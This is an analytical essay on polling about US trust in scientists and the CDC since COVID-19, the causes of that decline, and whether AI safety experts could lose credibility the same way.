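# The loss of trust in public health experts after COVID-19 as a warning for AI safety

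## What polls show about trust in scientists, the CDC and the WHO since 2019

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) is the US federal agency that issues national health guidance. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations agency for health, tracks outbreaks across borders, declares international emergencies and gives governments non-binding advice. Between 2020 and 2022, both agencies advised on the stay-at-home orders, school and business closures, mask rules and, from 2021, vaccine mandates that governments used against COVID-19. Many of these measures were precautionary, meaning that governments adopted them before the harm was certain. Americans' confidence in the experts behind them fell during the same years, mostly among Republicans. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) cite that history as a warning to AI safety experts, the researchers and policy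 specialists who study how advanced AI could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. These experts also ask for burdensome restrictions before the harm is proven, and the writers worry that they could lose public trust in the same way.

Estimates of how much trust health experts lost depend on what pollsters asked. The Pew Research Center measures confidence that scientists act in the public interest. Gallup asks people to rate the CDC's performance. Harvard's school of public health and the de Beaumont Foundation, which works on public health, measure trust in the CDC's recommendations. Someone can think the CDC handled the pandemic badly and still follow its advice on measles, so the three measures can move differently, and they have. All three cover only the United States.

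### Confidence in scientists

Since 2016 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans how much confidence they have in various groups "to act in the best interests of the public". They can answer a great deal, a fair amount, not too much or none at all, and Pew usually combines the top two answers. In the latest round, from October 20 to 26, 2025, Pew surveyed 5,111 adults, asking 2,565 of them about "scientists" and the other 2,546 about "medical scientists". *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) splits the series on scientists by party, counting independents who lean toward a party as members of it.

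| At least a fair amount of confidence in scientists (%) | All adults | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86 | 82 | 91 |
| April 2020 | 87 | 85 | 91 |
| November 2020 | 84 | 77 | 91 |
| December 2021 | 77 | 63 | 90 |
| September 2022 | 77 | 63 | 89 |
| October 2023 | 73 | 61 | 86 |
| October 2024 | 76 | 66 | 88 |
| October 2025 | 77 | 65 | 90 |

Most of the change in confidence in scientists has been among Republicans, whose confidence fell 22 points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has since stayed within a few points of that lower level. Democrats' confidence fell slightly by 2023 and then recovered. The gap between the parties grew from six points in spring 2020 to 25 points in October 2025. The share of Republicans with a great deal of confidence in scientists fell proportionally more than their overall confidence, from 27% in April 2020 to 13% in 2025.

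Confidence in medical scientists followed almost the same path. It was 87% in January 2019, rose to 89% in April 2020, fell to 78% by December 2021 and was 79% in October 2025. The share of people with a great deal of confidence fell from 43% at the start of the pandemic to 29%.

Pew's older and broader figures make the overall decline look less dramatic. In 2016, 76% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists, about the same as now, so a comparison that starts in 2019 or April 2020 starts from a high point. The lasting change is much more in who trusts scientists than in how many people do. Confidence in medical scientists was higher in 2016, at 84%, and has not returned to that level. Other groups have also lost trust since the pandemic began. Between April 2020 and October 2025, confidence fell by ten points for scientists, 13 for school principals, 12 for business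 leaders, eight for police officers and seven for the military. Scientists and the military still rank at the top of Pew's list, far above elected officials, in whom 28% of Americans have confidence.

### Ratings of the CDC's performance

Gallup asks a blunter question, telephoning about 1,000 adults to ask whether the CDC is doing an "excellent, good, only fair, or poor job". Only part of the sample rates each agency. About 700 people rated the CDC in September 2024, with a margin of error of five points. In Gallup's full series (2024), between 60% and 66% of Americans called the CDC's work excellent or good in most years from 2003 to 2019. The exception was November 2014, during the Ebola outbreak, when the figure dipped to 50%, but it was back at 66% three years later. It did not rebound in the same way after COVID-19. It fell from 64% in April 2019 to 40% in September 2021, then hardly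 moved and was 40% again in 2024.

The first 18 months of the pandemic and a change of president both fell between Gallup's 2019 and 2021 polls, which makes it harder to tell how much of the fall was due to COVID-19. Gallup's *Job Ratings of Many Key Federal Agencies Decline* (2021) gives the CDC's rating among Republicans as 71% in 2019 and 14% in 2021, while its rating among Democrats rose from 61% to 72%. Republicans also rated the other 12 agencies in the comparison lower once Joe Biden was in office, and their average drop across all 13 was 25 points. The CDC's rating among Republicans would therefore probably have fallen to some extent even without the pandemic. But its 57-point drop was more than twice the average and the largest for any agency, so it is hard to explain by the change of president alone.

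After the next change of president, the parties' views of the CDC moved in the other direction, but the national average hid much of the change. Gallup's *Americans' Job Ratings of Six Key U.S. Agencies Worsen* (2025) reports that the CDC's positive rating fell from 40% to 31% between September 2024 and September 2025. Axios' *CDC's public image craters yet again under RFK Jr* (2025) reports that the rating fell 31 points among Democrats, to 34%, and rose ten points among Republicans, to 29%. Because the two groups are of roughly equal size, the Republican rise offset part of the Democratic fall in the national figure. The gap between the parties shrank from 46 points to five, so a reader who saw only the 2025 figures could mistake these opposite shifts for agreement.

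The CDC's rating fell further in 2026. *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low* (Adkins, 2026) reports a September rating of 26%, the lowest in the series, with 44% of Americans calling the agency's performance poor. The rating had fallen to 20% among Democrats and risen to 32% among Republicans, still less than half of the 70% Republicans gave it in 2019. (Adkins counts people who lean toward a party with that party, which is why the 2019 figure differs slightly from Gallup's 71%.) Distrust of government in general may have added to the latest drop, since *Trust in Federal Government Sinks to New Depths* (Jones, 2026) reports record lows for all three branches.

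### Trust in the CDC's recommendations

*One Year In* (2026), from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, shows that trust in the CDC's health recommendations changed little between 2022 and early 2025, then fell sharply. The share of adults who trusted them "a great deal" or "somewhat" was 74% in February 2022, 77% in July 2023, 78% in November 2023 and 77% in March 2025. It was 50% in a poll of 2,205 adults between March 19 and April 1, 2026. This timing fits poorly with the usual account that the pandemic ruined the CDC's credibility. The earlier samples ranged from 1,430 to 4,208 people, and Harvard ran the 2022 and 2023 polls with different partners.

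Most of the drop came from Democrats, whose trust fell from 92% to 34% in one year. Over the same year, trust fell from 77% to 47% among independents and rose from 63% to 67% among Republicans. By then President Trump had returned to the White House, and his health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had replaced the CDC's leadership and cut back its routine vaccine recommendations.

The series begins in February 2022, after the steep falls that Pew and Gallup recorded, so any earlier loss of trust would not appear in it. When the emergency was over, about three-quarters of Americans, including most Republicans, still trusted the CDC's advice.

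A separate series shows broadly the same pattern but makes the details less clear. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, measures confidence that the CDC is "providing the public with trustworthy information about matters concerning public health". In its latest survey, of 1,904 adults in August 2026, 61% were confident, down from 72% in September 2024. The share who were very confident fell from 29% to 13%. The complete record, in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *ASAPH W30 Confidence in Health Care Providers and Federal Health Agencies Items* (2026), starts in April 2021, when the question was still about COVID-19 information. Confidence stayed between 72% and 77% until September 2024, so here too it was flat in the later pandemic years and dropped afterwards.

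The two series differ on the size and timing of the fall in trust in the CDC. Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, Harvard and de Beaumont recorded a loss of 27 points. Annenberg recorded a loss of four, from 66% to 62%, partly because its figure had already fallen by early 2025. That figure was 67% in a survey that closed on February 10, 2025, three days before the Senate confirmed Kennedy, so some people seem to have lost trust in the CDC because of the change of government alone, before he had changed anything. Annenberg's figure stopped falling after December 2025. The wording of the questions may explain some of the difference, since a person can reject a new vaccine schedule and still think most of the CDC's information is sound, but this is a guess. Both series are evidence of a substantial fall after the change of administration, but they don't establish whether it was closer to ten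 points or 30.

Levels of trust are even harder to compare across polls than changes in trust. In September 2024, 72% of Annenberg's respondents were confident in the CDC's information, while 40% of Gallup's called its work excellent or good. Another 27% of Gallup's respondents chose "only fair", and adding them would bring its figure to 67%. Whether the agency looks trusted or distrusted therefore depends largely on how the middle answer is counted. *How Americans View Federal Agencies* (Atske, 2026) reports a fourth kind of measure, favorability. Of 5,062 adults, 47% had a favorable opinion of the CDC and 39% an unfavorable one, in a survey that began on September 28, 2026, within weeks of the Gallup poll that produced the 26% figure.

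The choice of whether to count only "a lot" of trust or to include "some" also affects the much-quoted collapse of trust in doctors. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Comparison of Confidence in Custodians of Public Health* (2026) reanalyzed data from the COVID States Project, a university consortium that polled Americans from April 2020 on whether they trusted institutions to do the right thing on the coronavirus. Before 2023, the share who trusted hospitals and doctors "a lot" fell by 22 points, but the share who trusted them either "a lot" or "some" fell by only six. People had mostly moved from "a lot" to "some". Trust in the CDC fell by close to 20 points on either measure, which is evidence of a real pandemic-era loss that Annenberg's own polling, begun a year later, did not pick up. The COVID States sample was not random, so its levels deserve some caution.

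Trust in personal doctors has stayed high throughout the period. In August 2026, 87% of Annenberg's respondents were confident in the public health information they got from their own doctor, nurse or other provider, compared with 88% two years earlier. In the Harvard and de Beaumont poll, trust fell to 66% for state health departments and 70% for local ones, a smaller drop than the CDC's. In a February survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), respondents had significantly more confidence in career scientists at the federal agencies than in the agencies' leaders.

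Together with Pew's figures, this suggests that Americans judge scientists and the CDC separately. In October 2025, 90% of Democrats had confidence in scientists, a month after only 34% of them had given the CDC a good rating. Republicans' rating of the CDC had risen ten points over the year, but their confidence in scientists had not risen. The loss of trust in public health therefore includes both a Republican loss of confidence in scientists, which dates from 2020 and 2021 and has lasted through a change of president, and a drop in CDC ratings that depends on who runs the agency. The first is more relevant to AI safety experts, most of whom do not work for a federal agency.

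### The WHO and other countries

Americans divided by party over the WHO sooner than they did over scientists. In a Pew survey that began at the end of April 2020, 46% of US adults rated the WHO's handling of the outbreak excellent or good, including 62% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans. At almost the same time, the parties were only six points apart on trust in scientists, and most Republicans still trusted them. President Trump had announced a halt to US funding for the WHO two weeks before the survey began. A single survey cannot show how far opinion of the WHO had fallen, or whether Republicans had thought well of it before.

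Outside the United States, the evidence covers many countries but only a short period. *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries* (Cologna et al., 2025) surveyed 71,922 people, mostly in late 2022 and 2023. Respondents rated scientists' competence, integrity, goodwill and openness on scales from one to five. The average across countries was 3.62, and no country's average fell below the midpoint. People on the right trusted scientists less in the United States and several other Western countries, but political orientation had no clear relation to trust in most countries.

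These results are evidence against the idea that the world came out of the pandemic distrusting scientists. They cannot show whether trust had declined, because the survey measured each country only once and has no comparable figures from 2019. A country whose average had fallen from 4.1 to 3.7 during the pandemic would still have ranked among the more trusting countries.

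## Why trust fell and how distrust became resistance to precautions

Republicans and Democrats heard much the same national health advice in 2020 and 2021, but only Republicans lost much confidence in scientists, so officials' mistakes can't fully explain the decline. Most of the dispute is about how much those mistakes contributed. Some commentators blame officials for overstating what they knew or presenting value judgments as science, while others blame politicians for turning their supporters against the experts. Nearly all the evidence on these explanations comes from the United States.

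### What distrustful people say

SteelFisher, Findling and colleagues (2023) surveyed 4,208 US adults in February 2022 for *Trust In US Federal, State, And Local Public Health Agencies During COVID-19*. About 800 people who had less than "a great deal" of trust in the CDC's COVID-19 information rated possible reasons for their distrust as major, minor or irrelevant. Political influence on the agency's advice was a major reason for 74% of them, and conflicting recommendations for 73%. Only 35% said the CDC had done too little to stop the virus.

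Respondents with mild doubts about the CDC mostly objected to how it arrived at its advice and delivered it, while the most distrustful also objected to the precautions themselves. Among people who trusted the CDC "somewhat", political influence and conflicting advice were the only reasons that a majority called major. Among those who did not trust it at all, 76% also said its restrictions went too far, and 57% said they distrusted government in general.

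These answers are weaker evidence about causes than they look. People chose from a list, and someone who picked up distrust from a party leader is unlikely to say so. "Political influence" is also ambiguous. Respondents could have meant that the Trump White House pressured the CDC in 2020 or that the Biden White House did so later, and SteelFisher and colleagues did not break the answers down by party.

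### Overstated certainty and reversals

If officials present a guess as settled and then reverse it, people have a reason to doubt their next statement, even if the evidence for it is good. Roy Perlis, a Harvard psychiatrist who helps run the COVID States surveys, put much of the blame on misinformation, but he also said public health experts had hurt their own cause with "very definitive statements that we then had to walk back" (Esty, 2025, *Is There a Crisis of Trust in Science and Medicine?*).

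Masks are the best-known example. In February and March 2020, US officials told the public not to wear them, partly because they feared hospitals would run short. In early April the CDC recommended face coverings for everyone. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci (2024), writing in the New York Times, argues that officials should have been open about the shortage from the start, as she urged at the time. She says senior officials repeatedly hid the truth or their own uncertainty because they feared alarming people.

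The journalist Kevin Drum replied the same day in a blog post, *It's not COVID that killed trust in experts. It's politics*. He concedes that the early mask advice was "somewhat disingenuous", but says officials reasonably believed that masks were useful only around sick people until late March, when it became clear that people without symptoms could spread the virus. Fortune (2026) published a similar defense of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, on the grounds that the science was changing as he spoke.

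Tufekci and Drum also disagree about the six-foot distancing rule. Fauci told congressional investigators that it "sort of just appeared" and that he "was not aware of any studies" behind it. Tufekci takes this as an admission that officials had presented an unsupported rule as science. Drum reads it more narrowly, as a concession that three feet might have been enough. On either reading, the public had little way of knowing how weak the evidence for the exact distance was.

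Drum's defense is weakest on airborne spread. He says scientists were simply wrong and changed their advice quickly when new data came in. But in March 2020 the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne". Tufekci points out that researchers had long understood that the closely related SARS virus was airborne. The CDC did not list inhalation first among the ways the virus spreads until May 2021. Tufekci blames this delay for closed parks and for money wasted on plexiglass barriers instead of air filters. Drum answers that the CDC never recommended closing parks and that local officials closed them on their own. He is right to distinguish the CDC's advice from local officials' decisions, but many people probably didn't make that distinction.

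Tufekci makes a strong case that officials behaved badly, but she doesn't show that their behavior caused the fall in trust. The timing weakens her argument, because Republicans' confidence in scientists was still intact in late April 2020, after the mask reversal, and fell mostly after November 2020. The reversals may have reduced trust later, as critics retold them, but then the critics are part of the explanation too.

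Her best answer to Drum is a comparison with Britain. When she visited London in 2021, she found people taking whichever vaccine the National Health Service offered, although they too had a polarizing leader and plenty of online conspiracy theories. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that a country with divisive politics can still trust health advice.

### Value judgments presented as science

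An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure will prevent, but has no special authority on whether preventing them is worth months of lost schooling. That depends on how much weight people give to each. When officials say "the science" requires the closure, parents who would have chosen differently hear their values treated as a factual error. They may then doubt the infection estimates as well.

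Francis Collins, who directed the National Institutes of Health until the end of 2021, later admitted to this kind of narrowness. Public health officials, he said, "attach infinite value to stopping the disease and saving a life" and none to the disruption they cause. Other countries weighed the same considerations differently. Denmark reopened its primary schools in April 2020, while many large US districts taught remotely into 2021. Some experts also seemed to apply their standards unevenly. In June 2020 more than 1,000 health professionals signed a letter in which they supported protests against police violence but explicitly not protests against stay-at-home orders.

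In their 2025 book *In Covid's Wake*, the political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue that pandemic plans written before 2020 had warned that the evidence for broad closures was weak and the costs high. They argue that officials set those warnings aside and treated scientists who repeated them as cranks. Boston Review's *How Did We Fare on COVID-19?* asks whether US institutions fairly represented scientific opinion on the costs and benefits of the measures, and answers that "any objective assessment must conclude that they did not".

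Macedo and Lee also report that, before vaccines arrived, states with stricter measures did not have clearly lower death rates. This is weaker evidence against the measures than it may seem, since people in lightly regulated states often stayed home anyway and bad outbreaks could prompt stricter rules. Many researchers reject the wider revision of the pandemic's history. In *"The New York Times" Is Failing Its Readers Badly on Covid*, Gonsalves and Moore (2024), who research infectious disease and public health, complain of being told about a past they "do not recognize", though they were responding to newspaper essays, not to the book. Governors and school boards made many of the decisions for which people now blame scientists.

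Unlike the argument about reversals, the argument about values predicts a partisan split in the loss of trust. Conservatives who gave more weight to liberty, churchgoing or keeping businesses open had more to object to. Mills and St. Clair (2025), in *The Strange New Politics of Science*, cite a 2024 Pew survey in which almost half of Republicans said scientists disregard society's moral values, compared with a quarter of Democrats. Only 52% of Republicans called scientists honest, compared with 80% of Democrats. But people who had already turned against scientists for partisan reasons might well give the same answers, and no study has separated the two explanations.

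### Party cues and attacks by political leaders

Few people can check an epidemiological claim themselves, so they rely on leaders they already trust. If those leaders disagree along party lines, their supporters will too. This process is called politicization, and Drum holds Donald Trump and his allies mainly responsible for it. Trump announced on television that he would not wear a mask himself, and Drum says conservatives later spread conspiracy theories about the vaccines.

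The best evidence for party cues is how quickly opinion of the CDC changed when the White House changed hands. Republicans' trust in the agency rose after Trump returned to office, although *The Sad State of Trust in the CDC and FDA*, from the health policy research organization KFF, notes that they have never been known for their faith in government or public health. KFF attributes the rise to "partisan tribalism". This can't be the whole explanation, because the CDC's policies changed along with its leadership. A Democrat who stopped trusting the agency after it cut back its vaccine recommendations was reacting to a change in policy, and perhaps so was a Republican who approved of the cutback.

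Distrust of the vaccines is hard to explain by party cues alone. Mills (2023), in *Why So Many Americans Are Losing Trust in Science*, points out that private companies developed the vaccines with support from a Republican administration, which also streamlined the regulations. This should have made Republicans enthusiastic, but many came to distrust the vaccines more than Democrats did. Trust also varied with education, even within one party. In the survey Mills describes, 94% of Democrats with a college degree had confidence in scientists, compared with 65% of those with a high school diploma or less.

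Mills and St. Clair suggest that part of the causation runs the other way, with people who distrust experts moving to the right and people who trust them moving to the left. They think trust in distant experts depends on knowing some experts personally, or at least recognizing oneself in them. Religious Americans and those without degrees are less and less likely to do either. This may well explain why the parties had been drifting apart in their trust for years before COVID-19. It is a less convincing explanation of what happened during the pandemic, because Republicans' confidence in scientists fell steeply in under two years and people rarely change parties that fast.

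Scientists also added to the politicization. Several leading journals criticized Trump's handling of the pandemic before the 2020 election, and *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* tested the effect by telling a random half of participants about the endorsement. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted the journal much less, asked for fewer of its articles on vaccines and trusted scientists in general less. Biden supporters' trust hardly changed. The random assignment makes this unusually good evidence that the endorsement itself caused the loss of trust.

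The most likely account combines these explanations. Officials made real errors and sometimes hid their doubts, which gave critics plenty to object to, and party loyalty largely determined who lost trust in officials as a result. Nobody has measured how much each factor contributed.

### Whether candor costs compliance

Officials who hid their doubts usually feared that honesty would make people less careful. Experiments can test whether it does by giving comparable groups different messages.

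*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 participants, about half of them Danes and half Americans. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read open descriptions of its good or bad features. Openness about the bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered trust and made people more likely to endorse conspiracy theories, without increasing acceptance of the vaccine.

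Results on communicating uncertainty are more mixed than those on known drawbacks. In May and June 2020, Kreps and Kriner ran five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans on how politicians and the media talked about COVID-19 projections (*Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science*, 2020). Emphasizing the projections' uncertainty reduced trust in some contexts. Playing it down could raise support for science-based policy in the short term, but a later reversal could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. Criticism of the models did more damage when it came from Democrats than from Republicans. This is surprising if Republican attacks were the main problem, though people may take more notice of criticism from the party that usually defends scientists.

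Two other teams tested how people react when bad news follows. In December 2020, Stedtnitz and colleagues described a hypothetical vaccine to 2,165 participants, giving some of them ranges for its safety and effectiveness instead of single numbers. The ranges did not make people less willing to take the vaccine, and they partly protected confidence when the results later turned out worse than expected but still within the range. Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, gave 328 British adults either a certain or an uncertain government announcement about vaccine effectiveness, followed by conflicting information. Those given the certain version lost more trust in the government, and their intention to get vaccinated fell further, a modest effect of about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.34, 95% confidence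 interval 0.12 to 0.56).

Being open about a vaccine's drawbacks can therefore reduce compliance somewhat in the short term, while admitting uncertainty often does little harm. Both seem to protect trust, and the benefit of admitting uncertainty is clearest when the news later gets worse. But these were online experiments in which people read a few messages, mostly about vaccines. None followed people through two years of restrictions, so it is reasonable to infer a long-term benefit, but the experiments did not measure one.

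Officials can also lose trust by expressing more doubt than the evidence supports. In 2025 the CDC changed its information on vaccines and autism to emphasize uncertainty, although the research is fairly clear that there is no link. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read different versions of the CDC's information. According to the University of Erfurt, the new wording made people less willing to vaccinate and lowered their trust in the CDC.

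### From distrust to resistance

During the pandemic, some states moved legal authority over health emergencies from health agencies to elected officials. By September 2021, legislatures in at least 26 states had passed laws weakening public health powers. Idaho, for example, let county commissioners veto countywide health orders. No study cited here shows that lost trust led to these laws. Legislators may have objected to the restrictions themselves, or wanted the power for their own branch of government. Opposition to the restrictions could also have caused distrust, since people who hated the closures had a reason to stop trusting the agencies that recommended them. SteelFisher and colleagues found that most people with no trust in the CDC thought its restrictions went too far, but could not tell which opinion came first.

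The link between distrust and vaccination is better supported, but most of the evidence is correlational. In the survey Mills describes, nearly nine in ten Americans in the top quarter for trust in institutions said they were fully vaccinated against COVID-19, compared with half in the bottom quarter. Distrust may have led people to refuse the vaccine, but politics or education could also have influenced both their trust and their decision about vaccination.

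It is harder to say whether distrust of COVID-19 advice spread to childhood vaccines. Measles vaccination among US kindergartners fell from about 95% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.5% in 2024–25, while exemptions from required vaccines rose from 2.5% to 3.6%. Missed checkups during the pandemic probably account for some of the early fall, but not for the continued rise in exemptions. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* offers some evidence of a spillover. Of 763 people hesitant about COVID-19 vaccines, almost 35% said that the way scientists and politicians communicated about COVID-19 had made them more skeptical of vaccines in general. Most of these blamed incomprehensible messages, and about 61% said that key information was missing. These are self-reports, however, and respondents may have misremembered.

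People can also stop trusting an agency but keep following its older advice. CIDRAP's *Poll reveals plunging trust in CDC guidance* reports that childhood vaccines kept broad public support even as trust in the CDC fell. Scientists, on the other hand, may have lost more influence than trust. Someone can think well of them and still follow a relative, friend or celebrity who seems just as trustworthy and whose advice is easier to live with. This would fit the generally high levels of trust that surveys find around the world. It fits American Republicans less well, because their confidence in scientists fell.

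The US withdrawal from the WHO is the weakest evidence that public distrust led to action. Trump ordered it on his first day back in office in January 2025, citing the organization's handling of COVID-19 among other complaints, and it took effect a year later. But he was already hostile to the WHO by 2020, when he halted its US funding. That was before most of the fall in Republicans' trust in scientists, and his hostility may have contributed to it.

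## The argument that AI safety experts could lose credibility the same way

Writers who apply the pandemic's lessons to AI disagree about what went wrong in the pandemic, so they draw different lessons. Some think governments listened to the wrong experts, some that emergency institutions overreached, and others that too many predicted disasters never happen. Most of them oppose sweeping new rules for AI and use the comparison more to argue against such rules than to advise AI safety experts on keeping the public's trust. They argue mainly by analogy, so the strength of their arguments depends heavily on how similar the two cases are.

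### The wrong experts

The economist Tyler Cowen made an early version of the argument in a May 2023 Bloomberg column, *AI Experts Aren’t Always Right About AI*. He argues that health experts lost the public's trust because they dominated decisions without weighing the trade-offs, and that AI researchers who call for a pause also ignore trade-offs. He says AI might cure cancer or help against climate change, and a pause might let China get ahead. He concludes that Americans are about to trust the wrong experts again. Someone who counts only the dangers of AI will favor a pause, much as an official who counts only infections will favor closing schools.

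Cowen's list of pandemic failures includes long school closures and needless economic damage, but also botched testing and slow vaccination. The last two are failures to do enough, so his argument supports more intervention in some cases and less in others. Applied to AI, it could justify both spending much more on safety tests and opposing a pause. Cowen would rather build the technology and fix problems along the way, "sometimes even in a hurried fashion".

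The argument is weakened because its trade-offs depend on the probability of existential risk from AI, which economists can't supply either. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The hope of curing cancer easily outweighs a one-in-a-million risk, but hardly affects the decision if the risk is one in ten. Cowen partly concedes this when he says the debate is "still largely about priors", and he lists his own, such as a belief that decentralized societies are robust and that intelligence matters less in human affairs than AI researchers suppose. He may be right, but these are not findings of economics. His argument is stronger when he asks who has studied how a large number of competing AI systems would check one another, since computer scientists have no special training in that.

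A dispute in September 2026 fits his argument better than the pause debate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published an open letter describing five cases in which researchers had used its model, Claude, to modify viruses. One case involved making a dangerous bird flu spread more easily between mammals. *Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) collects the reactions of biologists, several of whom thought Amodei was overreacting. The virologist Kristian Andersen said many of the examples were "just basic research" with frightening names. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the net effect on biological risk "modest" for now.

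These biologists know much better than an AI executive how hard it is to turn a design into a working pathogen. But they can't see what Anthropic's users ask for, as Anthropic can, and they have their own interests. Andersen said he worried that a company could decide which research is too dangerous and shut it down. It isn't obvious who the right experts are, and a government that wanted good advice would need both groups.

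Critics also doubt the motives of people who work in AI. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) argues that most predictions by people in the industry have been wrong and that working there makes them less reliable commentators. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) points out that a warning of extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Health officials did not have this problem because the CDC was not selling a product. The suspicion is a good reason to want confirmation from people with no stake in the company giving the warning, but it applies much less to researchers outside the industry.

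### Institutions that overreach

In January 2026 the Brownstone Institute, a US think tank that has opposed lockdowns since its founding in 2021, published Roger Bate's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic*, which focuses on institutions rather than experts. Bate's premise is that only governments and international bodies are likely to have the power to slow or stop AI. He says the pandemic showed that when such bodies believe the stakes are existential, they rely on worst-case models, treat dissent as a moral failing and rarely admit mistakes. He concludes that the bodies able to restrain AI have, through their conduct, given the least reason to trust them to use that power with restraint, and that fear of AI could lead to controls that are harder to undo than the technology. The Spectator Australia's *No sacred cows* makes a similar complaint, calling the experts' record on the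 2008 financial crisis and COVID "less than stellar".

Bate does not say AI is harmless, but he thinks private companies are easier to correct than governments. A company that makes a mistake can be sued, lose customers to competitors and damage its reputation, while a government can call a failure necessary or keep it secret.

He says authorities rarely surrender emergency powers, but events after the pandemic partly contradict this. The US emergency ended in 2023, and by then many state legislatures had weakened their health agencies' powers. He also overestimates how well markets correct companies. Lawsuits and bad publicity work only after someone discovers the harm, and they would be useless after an extinction. His premises support limits on regulators, such as expiry dates and court review, at least as well as they support having no new regulators.

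The comparison with COVID spread in September 2026, during a wave of alarm about AI. In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, published in the online magazine UnHerd, Lind (2026) argues that existing laws, with some modifications, are enough. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under Joe Biden, had both just said something similar. He sees AI as a tool with different uses in defense, commerce and medicine, and thinks lawmakers are wrong to try to regulate it as a single technology. Unlike Bate, he has little faith in self-regulation, because most of the successes its supporters cite come from industries that could do fairly little harm to the public.

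Lind's approach works better for an AI system that reads X-rays than for an AI agent, which carries out tasks on its own and can move from one field to another. It also relies on laws that mostly punish harm after it happens. That may be adequate for fraud or a defective product, but no one could be prosecuted after the human extinction that some people fear.

The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), by the conservative activist Gary Bauer, is openly partisan. Bauer writes that Democratic governors used a real disease as an excuse to shut down the economy before the 2020 election, and that Democrats are now using panic about AI before the midterms. He accepts that AI has dangers and favors caution, but says that slowing down would give China the lead. His history is selective, since the Republican governors of Ohio and Florida also ordered people to stay home in spring 2020. He agrees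 that the virus was serious and killed many vulnerable people, so by his own account the warning was sound and politicians misused it. Political misuse of AI warnings would likewise be little evidence of whether those warnings are correct.

### Warnings without a disaster

The most familiar version of the argument is the fable of the boy who cried wolf. Experts forecast a disaster that doesn't happen, and people stop listening, even when a later warning is true. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls alarm about AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including predictions of mass famine in the 1960s and 1970s.

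One of CSIS's examples of a false alarm weakens its argument. In 2019 a commentator forecast a pandemic with a death toll that would quickly reach the tens of millions. CSIS counts this as a false alarm because COVID-19 killed seven million people over three years, but that figure includes only confirmed deaths. The WHO estimates that about 15 million more people than expected died in 2020 and 2021 alone. The forecast may have been somewhat too high, but the commentator warned of a deadly pandemic months before one began.

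People can also judge a warning false because the precautions it prompted prevented the harm, a tendency called the preparedness paradox. The usual example is Y2K. Many older computer programs stored years as two digits and might have read 2000 as 1900, so programmers spent years repairing them. Little went wrong on January 1, 2000, and some people decided the danger had been a hoax. The repairs had attracted much less attention than the predictions of disaster. People still dispute how much the repairs achieved, because countries that spent far less, such as Italy, also had few failures. But those countries may have relied less on computers or benefited from repairs to shared software.

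A similar problem arose with COVID-19. In March 2020 a model from Imperial College London projected about 2.2 million US deaths if neither governments nor individuals did anything to slow the virus. The actual toll was over a million, but people did a great deal to slow the virus, so the lower number doesn't refute the projection. Still, the pandemic is a poor example of a false alarm, because the disaster did happen. Critics mostly dispute whether the precautions did more good than harm.

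Some people who worry about AI have concluded that institutions can't win this argument. Trust usually recovers after authorities handle many small emergencies well, and AI may become dangerous before there have been enough of them. They propose that individuals rather than institutions should persuade the public. This avoids the public's distrust. But an individual has no procedure for correcting mistakes and is an easy target for personal attacks, as Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, found after he warned of extinction in September 2026.

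Defenders of AI safety experts reply that the accusation of crying wolf is mostly unfair. People once feared that railways would cause madness and that electricity would electrocute them, but not that either would end humanity. Some members of the public did fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a giant particle accelerator, would destroy the Earth, but physicists reassured them, whereas many leading AI researchers share the public's fear of AI. Critics seldom cite a specific prediction of AI catastrophe whose date has passed. The 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause named no date for a disaster. That year Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the technology behind current AI, expected AI to surpass human intelligence in five to 20 years, so his forecast can't be proven wrong before 2043. Asking for precautions also doesn't mean predicting that disaster is certain without them.

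The record so far supports this reply, but it has two weaknesses. Some groups proposed strict rules for models that others had already released without catastrophe, which people could reasonably see as a false alarm. Also, a forecast that no one can check for decades keeps the forecaster from being proved wrong but gives people little reason to believe it. At least one defender concedes that the accusation will be fair if AI capable of disempowering humanity hasn't appeared by the mid-2030s.

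The more confidently someone forecasts a harm that does not occur, the more credibility they should lose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener thinks a warner is equally likely to be reliable or an alarmist. A reliable warner states the true risk, while the true risk behind an alarmist's warning is always 1%. The warner forecasts a harm at 10%, and it does not occur. The chance of that was 90% if the warner is reliable and 99% if not, so the listener's belief that the warner is reliable should fall only slightly, from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. If the warner had forecast the harm at 90%, that belief should fall to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.99), or about 9%.

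| Forecast | Belief in the warner if no harm occurs | Belief in the warner if the harm occurs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48% | 91% |
| 90% | 9% | 99% |

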